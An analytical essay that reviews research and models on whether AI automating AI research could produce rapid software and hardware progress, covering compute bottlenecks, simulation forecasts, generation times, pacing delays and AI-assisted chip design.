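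The case for a high ceiling depends on what researchers could do instead of running more of the usual experiments, such as running smaller ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly what one H100 can do in a day. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was enough for tens of millions of projects that size.

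This is good evidence that important ideas can start small, but Barnett counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced successful ideas. That leaves out failed ideas and most later tests on larger models. If one idea in 50 works, each success could take 50 times as much compute as Barnett counts. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take about 25,000 times as much compute as the Transformer did. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it, and Barnett expects that they would economise if it were scarce.

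Experiments could also come to need less computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Labour and experiments both double, so neither becomes scarce, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu exclude this in their second version because they assume that the largest models become more capable with every gain. But a company could hold its models' capability steady for a while and use each gain to reduce the computing power they need. It would have many more AI researchers, though they wouldn't be any smarter. The computing power needed for training would also have to fall about as fast as that needed to run the models, or the number of experiments would still limit progress.

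Davidson points out that the world can run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but would have been enormous a few years earlier. Davidson's argument is therefore evidence against the claim that researchers need nearly full-size experiments, but we can't infer from it what would happen if experiments of every size stopped growing.

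Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute for experiments. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so developers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. One of the nine, ZeRO, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, but only for short tests, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could easily spare that many. These efficiency gains are useful, but they run out as the chips approach full efficiency.

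Forethought stresses that only one of these routes has to work, since companies would choose whichever made the best use of abundant labour. This is a fair point about how an explosion might start, but to keep accelerating through many doublings, a company would need a route that kept producing gains, or a steady supply of new routes.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if researchers can use them to predict what will work in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that the most important improvements have been much more valuable at large scale.

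They first removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes. At a higher level of performance, which takes more compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage grew to 29-fold. They extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and arrived at the following breakdown:

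| Source of improvement since 2012 | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a training run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, all the improvements together might reduce the computing power needed by only a factor of 20.

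If this is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. On fixed hardware, those gains would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but don't improve compared with an ordinary Transformer. Attributing the whole 63% to researchers would make an estimate of r far too high.

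In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. The model rules out a software explosion by assumption. Compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to separate the effect of more compute from that of more research.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence has a large gap. Their biggest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated from these small models across several orders of magnitude. They didn't run experiments on training data, and they left out improvements made after 2023 or after a model's main training.

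Their experiments also show that a scale-dependent improvement isn't always hard to find. The Transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny models, and comparing several sizes was enough to show its advantage growing. An automated researcher could run the same comparison on thousands of new designs. An improvement is harder to find if it does nothing for small models or makes them worse. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew. But a good researcher could have calculated the memory saving without training a large model.

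Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used small experiments to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. They recommended too little data, and DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022. This correction produced the 3.7-fold gain in the table. The error came partly from the small size of the original experiments, but also from how the researchers counted parameters and from a setting they kept constant. More careful researchers might have avoided some of the error without more compute.

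In a 2026 assessment, Epoch AI says scale-dependent progress makes a software explosion seem less likely, but not impossible. It considers Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation a serious weakness and thinks better data may explain much of recent progress. AI capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is difficult to explain if progress comes mainly from larger training runs. If better data can produce such gains, automated researchers might be able to keep improving models on the same chips.

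However, some gains from data are less helpful than they look. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. A company could use distillation to run many more AI researchers, but it would still need another way to improve its best model.

Epoch AI gives roughly a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year. Forethought, which is more optimistic about ways round the bottleneck, gives a 10–40% chance of a gain that large in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's estimate falls within Forethought's range, so they disagree about the bottleneck less than one would expect from their arguments. Both figures are personal judgements, and a smaller explosion would be more likely on either view.

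### Could a trial settle it?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much they achieve. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ. No results seem to have come out by early December 2026.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 lead authors, and found that papers backed by more computing power tend to receive more citations. But a successful group may attract both better researchers and more money for chips, so we can't tell from this correlation how much the chips helped. Assigning computing budgets to groups at random would solve this problem.

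A trial that varied only compute would have the same limitation as Greenblatt's estimate, so a trial would also need to vary labour, for example by giving some teams ten times as many researchers. If labour has half the weight and σ is 1, the larger teams should achieve 3.2 times as much as the smaller ones, however much compute they have. If σ is 0.5 with the same weight, they should achieve 1.8 times as much with the normal amount of compute, but only 9% more with a tenth of it. Even a fairly small trial should be able to detect a difference that large.

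AI agents would be convenient for studying this question because researchers can run the same agent many times with different budgets. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared each coding agent only with itself across 312 runs, and reports a correlation of 0.55 between the share of its compute budget an agent used and its score. But compute use wasn't assigned at random, and agents may keep going longer when their search is going well. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research tasks typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of their remaining compute on retries, debugging and similar experiments. Poor judgement probably limited those agents more than compute did.

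*TasteVal* (2026) tests this kind of judgement more directly. An AI decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. The AI has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 to get the best score it can. Repeating the test with budgets of 4 and 400 hours would be a cheap way to measure the extent to which better choices can replace compute.

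But a trial on one chip can't show whether its discoveries would work in the largest models. Researchers would have to test at least some of them in a full-size training run, and only a few companies have enough compute for that.

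## How fast and how far could AI improve on fixed hardware?

Without trials that vary compute and labour, nobody knows how much a shortage of experiments would slow automated research. Modellers can still choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and see what happens in most runs of the model.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), written for Forethought, simulates AI progress at a company whose supply of chips stays fixed. The simulation starts when the company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that better software would then produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

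A "year of progress" here means the progress that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. They assume that hardware and software each contributed half, so for software alone to produce three years of progress in one, it has to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

### What goes into the simulation

The simulation draws values at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
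|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research labour, with experiment compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The returns in the second row are r multiplied by labour's weight in research, so they are already reduced to account for fixed experiment compute. Progress accelerates while they are above 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/returns − 1)) times as long as the one before, or about 0.97 times as long with the middle values. The returns then fall slightly with each doubling and reach zero at the limits of software.

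Research labour jumps 900-fold on the first day, but progress speeds up much less. Davidson and Houlden calculate that having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips. Having the researchers think 30 times as fast involves no duplication, but they still need experiments, so progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers equivalent to a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious central estimate of 8-fold, since weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

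The middle value for returns comes from a longer chain of adjustments than Forethought's earlier estimate did. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, the figure for image recognition, and raise it to 4 to account for gains in capability and improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, and to 1.7 because some past progress came from trying ideas at hardware scales that nobody had used before. They subtract another 0.5, leaving 1.2, because software will be closer to its limits by the time AI can automate research. Small changes to these adjustments matter. For example, Davidson and Houlden double the estimate for gains in capability, as a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would bring the final figure to about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

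With the middle value of every input, acceleration adds little to the first year's progress. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, rises to 10 or 11 times, and begins to slow after four or five months. The first year contains about four years of AI progress, roughly what a constant eightfold pace would produce. Achieving three years of progress in one therefore depends mainly on the initial jump, while achieving ten would usually also require sustained acceleration.

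Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits an especially uncertain input, and it strongly affects the ten-year result. In about 40% of the simulations, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, so those simulations can't reach ten years of progress, however fast AI improves. But even the closest limits leave room for three years of progress.

For the three-year result, the more important assumption is probably that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, σ, is exactly 1. If σ were 0.83, with equal weights on labour and compute and the middle values for everything else, progress would slow down from the first day. The first year would contain less than two years of AI progress instead of about four. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is important, but their percentages don't include uncertainty about it.

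Some newer evidence points the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. If all of that came from the software half of progress, AI would be making software improve about 2.4 times as fast, which is already more than the simulation's lowest value for full automation. METR's range for the total speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3, but an eventual jump of only 2 now looks too low.

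Speeding up research before full automation also uses up some of the available improvements. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, at 59%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one rose to 32%. They suspect that the chance of ten years rose because they also assumed more favourable returns and more distant limits.

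### Why rounds of improvement matter

In the equation behind the simulation, progress is continuous, so each tiny gain in software immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because an AI has to finish designing and building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether capability can reach infinity in finite time.

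Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of the AI's current capability. An AI that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. Its capability eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is always finite because the AI completes finitely many rounds by any date and each adds a finite amount. If the AI instead improved continuously, at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current capability, its capability would become infinite after one year.

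To reach infinite capability in finite time, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in that time. It could do this if the rounds lasted 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, which add up to 2 years. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI systems that design ever-faster chips has this form. But rounds can become arbitrarily short and still add up to infinite time, as they do if they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on.

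Ord's theorem therefore requires that the generation times have a finite sum and that capability grow without bound from round to round. Beyond that, the size of each gain hardly matters. Adding 1 to capability in every round makes it infinite in finite time if the generation times have a finite sum, but no finite gain per round does so if they don't.

Now suppose that rounds halve in length until they reach a week and can't get any shorter:

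| Time since the start | Rounds completed, if they keep halving | Rounds completed, if none is shorter than a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 years | 2 | 2 |
| Just under 1.97 years | 6 | 6 |
| 2 years | Infinitely many | 7 |
| 3 years | – | 59 |

Ord thinks each round of improvement almost certainly has some minimum time. If so, and if each round brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord expects progress to start as exponential growth at human speed, become faster than exponential as rounds get shorter, and settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed. It would then level off as capability approached its ceiling.

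That steeper exponential could still be extremely fast. If each round in the last column doubled algorithmic efficiency, then less than three months after the two-year mark, efficiency would have risen a million-fold. Before the end of the third year, it would have risen by 16 orders of magnitude, the most that Davidson and Houlden's simulation allows. Progress could reach the limits of software long before the one-week floor mattered much.

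Progress could also be dangerous without accelerating for long. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have much less time to keep up.

The theorem also means that it is harder to tell where a real explosion is heading. Capability could grow 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever, yet remain finite at every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of growth that reaches infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

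### Does every round need a new training run?

If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, a company could complete only four rounds a year.

Four rounds of improvement could be enough for an intelligence explosion. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so fitting three years of progress into four rounds would require a 5.6-fold gain per round. Fitting in ten years of progress would require a gain of more than 300-fold per round, which seems much less likely.

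The company could also use some of its software progress to shorten training runs, since each doubling of algorithmic efficiency can halve the training time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. They estimate that, without retraining, the pace doubles after roughly five doublings of software. Halving the training time requires one more doubling, which brings the total to roughly six.

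Accounting for retraining barely changed the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57%, compared with 56% without retraining, and the chance of ten years of progress in one was 19%, compared with 17%. Retraining slows acceleration, but it also makes the later slowdown more gradual, because companies have time for longer training runs when progress is slowing. The calculation assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs. An eightfold speed-up would cut a three-month run to about 11 days, and a second would cut it to less than a day and a half.

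AI could make many improvements without a new model, such as by rewriting its scaffolding, finding better prompts or fine-tuning an existing model. Ord says some of these feedback loops take only seconds, compared with months for pretraining and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology.

The shortest loops are likely to soon stop producing gains, though. An agent that keeps redesigning the scaffolding around the same model may improve for a while, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but it still has that model's weaknesses. Davidson and Houlden also suspect that such techniques have strongly diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same. So a company would probably use quick improvements between training runs but still need new models for the largest gains.

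### What happens when a company delays training?

A recent delay at Anthropic gives some idea of how much one training run matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates that effect.

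The estimate is so low mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. Existing models can still write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. When pretraining starts, the company can use whatever the models have found, and so make up most of the lost time.

Delaying the use of new models for research has a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if companies did this for every improvement from January 2027, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the intelligence explosion.

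Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delays aren't longer because research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

In Ord's terms, a mandatory wait sets a minimum generation time for the loop that runs through new models, while postponing a single training run lengthens only one round. Neither stops people and existing models from improving software in other ways. These figures are all highly uncertain forecasts from one group's model, so the estimate of two or three days could easily be wrong. But it seems reasonable that a company would lose much less than six weeks if most of its research continued.

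### How many researchers can work at once?

Even within one round, a company may have more automated researchers than it can use. The standard growth equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

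Trammell proposes a separate input called parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to coordinate them. Suppose a company can run 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only one million. Better software that lets it run 40 million would not speed up its research.

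Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the supply of researchers, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, as usual. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

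AI systems can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of the same model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Coordination wouldn't remove every delay, because many of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't reduce the time needed for the longest chain of dependent calculations in each experiment. Faster chips would reduce that time, and so can software that uses fewer steps. Once software has removed the unnecessary steps, though, the speed of the hardware sets the minimum generation time. This is one reason an explosion on fixed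 hardware might need faster chips to continue at full speed, even if it had plenty of slower ones.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find out when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Without such measurements, it's hard to know whether duplication would start to limit progress at a thousand researchers or a billion.

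Making AI researchers better could speed up progress even when adding more of them wouldn't. In the AI Futures Project's model, improvements in research taste (judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean) can alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with one forecaster's settings, and in 88% when *TasteVal* substituted its own measurement of how quickly taste improves. The higher figure depends on assumptions about the parts of research taste that *TasteVal*'s test doesn't measure.

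### Where would fixed hardware stop the gains?

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. As Davidson and Houlden put it, a basic calculator will never match the thinking of a top human expert, however good its program. They estimate how far away the limits are by comparing AI with human learning.

By their estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. If training an AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28, human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden allow for a difference of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They then ask how much better than human learning an ideal method could be:

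| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| Extending the differences that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
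| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. They then add the gap between AI and human learning, which brings their total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

The first row is the largest and perhaps the least reliable. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. A rule of thumb for language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per parameter, so by that standard the brain gets far too little data. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and it's not obvious that one second of experience should count as one piece of data.

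The gap between AI and human learning is better evidence of room for improvement, because people already learn that efficiently. But existing chips may not allow it. The brain's hardware and learning method evolved together, whereas a software explosion would have to use chips that engineers designed for other algorithms, with different limits on memory access.

For comparison, the 700-fold gain in training efficiency since GPT-2 is slightly less than 3 orders of magnitude. The simulation assumes that software can still improve by at least twice that many orders of magnitude after AI has automated research. Some researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, which at recent rates would be only about a year of AI progress in total.

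Acceleration would also end well before software reached its limits. In the simulation, returns that start at 1.2 fall below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, or slightly less than 2 orders of magnitude in the middle case. Davidson and Houlden admit that their assumption of a gradual decline could be wrong. Returns might stay high until software was almost perfect, or collapse early because further progress needed enormous experiments.

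AI may reach other limits sooner. Ord suggests that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm on the same hardware. Training data may lack information that an AI needs, especially knowledge that people never write down. Much recent progress has also relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks. In that case, a company could make its AI vastly more efficient without making it better than people at everything. New chips wouldn't necessarily help, since these problems would require a new kind of algorithm or more information about the world.

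## How could AI improve its own hardware, and how quickly?

Better software can't take an AI past the limits of its chips, so at some point further progress would need better chips or more of them. AI could help with both. If it designed faster chips, AI running on them would finish the next design sooner.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose chips double in speed every two years when researchers work at a steady pace, and AI systems running on the newest chips take over the research. After two years, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the chips would be infinitely fast.

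Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gives a more careful version, in which AI systems join the human researchers gradually, as money buys them. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

- **c** is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI systems. It starts at 1.
- **x** is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
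- **R** is yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
- **A** is about 0.173, which makes x double every four years if people do all the research.

Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys even more researchers. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and the squared term makes c reach infinity in finite time. That takes about four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21 years if R is 0.01, so with a hundredth of the spending it takes less than five times as long.

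Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop working. But he thought the research community could well grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. At that size, the price of computing in the model halves every two weeks. He considered the continuing fall in price the critical assumption, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

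### How little feedback is enough?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be for speed to become infinite. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which then produce knowledge faster. Speed then becomes infinite, but Moravec considered the assumption too optimistic because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that speed still becomes infinite if it rises only with the square of knowledge. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

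Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the result in one line:

dx/dt = x^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, x becomes infinite after a time equal to 1/(p − 1) divided by its initial growth rate. With initial growth of 10% a year, x becomes infinite after 10 years if p is 2, 100 years if p is 1.1, and 1,000 years if p is 1.01.

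So a growth model needs very little feedback to reach infinity, but it might take centuries to get there. Sandberg (2009) argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that how plausible such a model is depends mainly on how well it fits growth before that point.

### What breaks the series?

Chips get harder to improve, contrary to Solomonoff's assumption, but that alone wouldn't prevent the explosion. By Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law, each doubling of chip density took about 15% more work than the one before. With that correction, the second doubling in the two-year series takes 14 months instead of 12, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. Even if each doubling of research effort brought only two doublings of density, instead of about five, the total would be less than seven years.

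Capital is a bigger problem. Solomonoff counts the money spent on computers for AI researchers, but not the money spent on developing each generation of chips or equipping the factories. A single advanced factory can cost more than $20 billion, and its owners expect to earn that back over years. But near the end of the series, a new generation of chips would make their equipment obsolete every few weeks.

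Factory time does the most damage, because faster thinking doesn't shorten it automatically. Suppose the design work for each doubling still takes two years, one year, six months and so on, but the AI designers must then wait for the new chips before they speed up:

| Wait for each new generation of chips | Doublings within ten years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinitely many, within four years | Infinite |
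| 3 months | 24 | 17 million-fold |
| 6 months | 12 | 4,000-fold |
| 1 year | 6 | 64-fold |

An ordinary doubling every two years would give a 32-fold gain over the same decade, so with a one-year wait per generation, even infinitely fast design work would eventually only double the pace. This illustrates Ord's result that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth. The table slightly understates the possible pace, because companies can start on one generation before the previous one is in use, though the AI designers would then have to run on older chips.

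### Two ways to improve hardware

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought separates a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots make more of them:

| | Chip technology loop | Chip production loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work now | Researchers and engineers at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Miners, builders, equipment makers and factory staff |
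| Main delay | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | Years to build new factories |
| Room for improvement | About a million-fold | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The chip technology loop covers all the thinking these companies do to improve chips. AI could in principle do that work without robots, although testing a new material or manufacturing process requires a physical laboratory.

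Forethought expects AI to automate chip technology after software because the work is more varied, physical tests give slower feedback than running a program, and experienced engineers pass much of their expertise to junior ones without writing it down. Chip production would probably come last because it needs capable robots all along the supply chain, from mines to factories.

The slower loop could be more powerful, though. Forethought puts the chance that it could sustain acceleration by itself at about 80%, compared with about 65% for chip technology. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

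### From a design to a working chip

The delay in the chip technology loop depends heavily on what changes. A factory can often start making a new design within weeks if the design suits its existing equipment. A new ASML machine takes much longer to have an effect because someone has to build it and install it in a factory first.

Google's sixth-generation AI chip, Trillium, gives an idea of how long the whole process takes. For an advanced chip, engineers commonly take one to three years to choose the overall structure, design and check the circuits, and decide where everything goes. They then send the finished design for manufacture, which is called "taping out" the chip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives October 2022 as Trillium's tape-out date.

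An advanced chip usually spends three to five months in the factory because manufacturing takes many hundreds of steps. Packaging and testing add several weeks. Engineers then test the first chips in complete systems, and a serious fault can force them to correct the design and wait for another batch. Google announced its Trillium AI chip in May 2024 and made it generally available to cloud customers that December, 26 months after finishing the design.

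Google starts designing its next chip before the last one is ready. It taped out the TPU v5e in August 2020, the v5p in September 2021 and Trillium in October 2022, roughly one a year, but didn't launch the v5e publicly until August 2023. Google may have used the v5e internally before then, but designing a new chip clearly doesn't require using the previous generation, and the full loop of using chips to design new ones and then producing them takes longer than the gap between designs.

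Replacing the old chips also takes time. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year, so Forethought estimates that factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. It would take about seven months if the number of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, as an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. A company could equip its most important project sooner by giving it the first new chips.

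### A new factory and its power

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, started construction in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. Construction is faster in Taiwan, at around two years, but even there TSMC has to order the most complicated machines long in advance. An AI that needed more of those machines might first have to expand the factories that make them.

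The new chips also need electricity. A factory that made a million AI chips a year, each using one kilowatt, would add about a gigawatt of demand every year, not counting cooling. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the United States, a typical power project that began operating in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier.

In 2024, xAI got a data centre with 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by using an existing building and bringing in mobile gas turbines. So installation can be very quick when the chips and generators already exist. Doing this all over the world at once would be much harder, because manufacturers would have to build more generators, and by 2025 those making large gas turbines already had years of orders to fill.

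A company could build a factory, a data centre and a power plant at the same time, so the total might be four or five years instead of ten. That is still far longer than a three-month training run.

Factories for computing hardware might not always take four years to build. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day, and each new fly has a brain, so nature can make computing hardware from simple materials very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run any software we choose, and nobody knows how to build a factory that reproduces like a fly. The example is therefore little help in predicting the first few years after AI automates research.

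### What has AI done for chip design so far?

The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put the components of a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a board game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first practises on parts of older chips, and gets better and faster with experience. According to Google DeepMind, it takes hours to produce a layout that would take people weeks or months.

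Google has used AlphaChip to lay out more of each new chip. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wiring than human experts, and 25 blocks of Trillium with 6.2% less.

Shortening every wire in a chip by 6.2% would cut its energy use by less than 6.2%, because wires use only part of the energy. If they used half, the chip would use about 3% less energy, and it would take about 22 gains of that size to double its efficiency. AlphaChip's speed also has a limited effect on the schedule. Even if it saved two months, Trillium's customers would still have waited 26 months after the design was finished.

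Critics doubt that AlphaChip is better than older software. In *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Patrick Madden compares results on 18 chip designs and finds that Google's method used 35% more wiring than an academic program called RePlAce. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov adds that Google's publicly released code took 32.31 hours on a placement task, compared with 12.5 hours for simulated annealing, a classic method, and 0.05 hours for a commercial program from Cadence. Markov makes the case at length in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, where he also complains that Google withheld important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce its original results.

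Both sets of figures rely on tests by researchers at the University of California, San Diego. Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, say those tests were unfair because the researchers skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training early and chose older kinds of chip. On one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach what it could do in 6 hours with it. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. But licensing terms prevent them from publishing a comparison that outsiders could check.

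Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the complaints and upheld the work in 2024.

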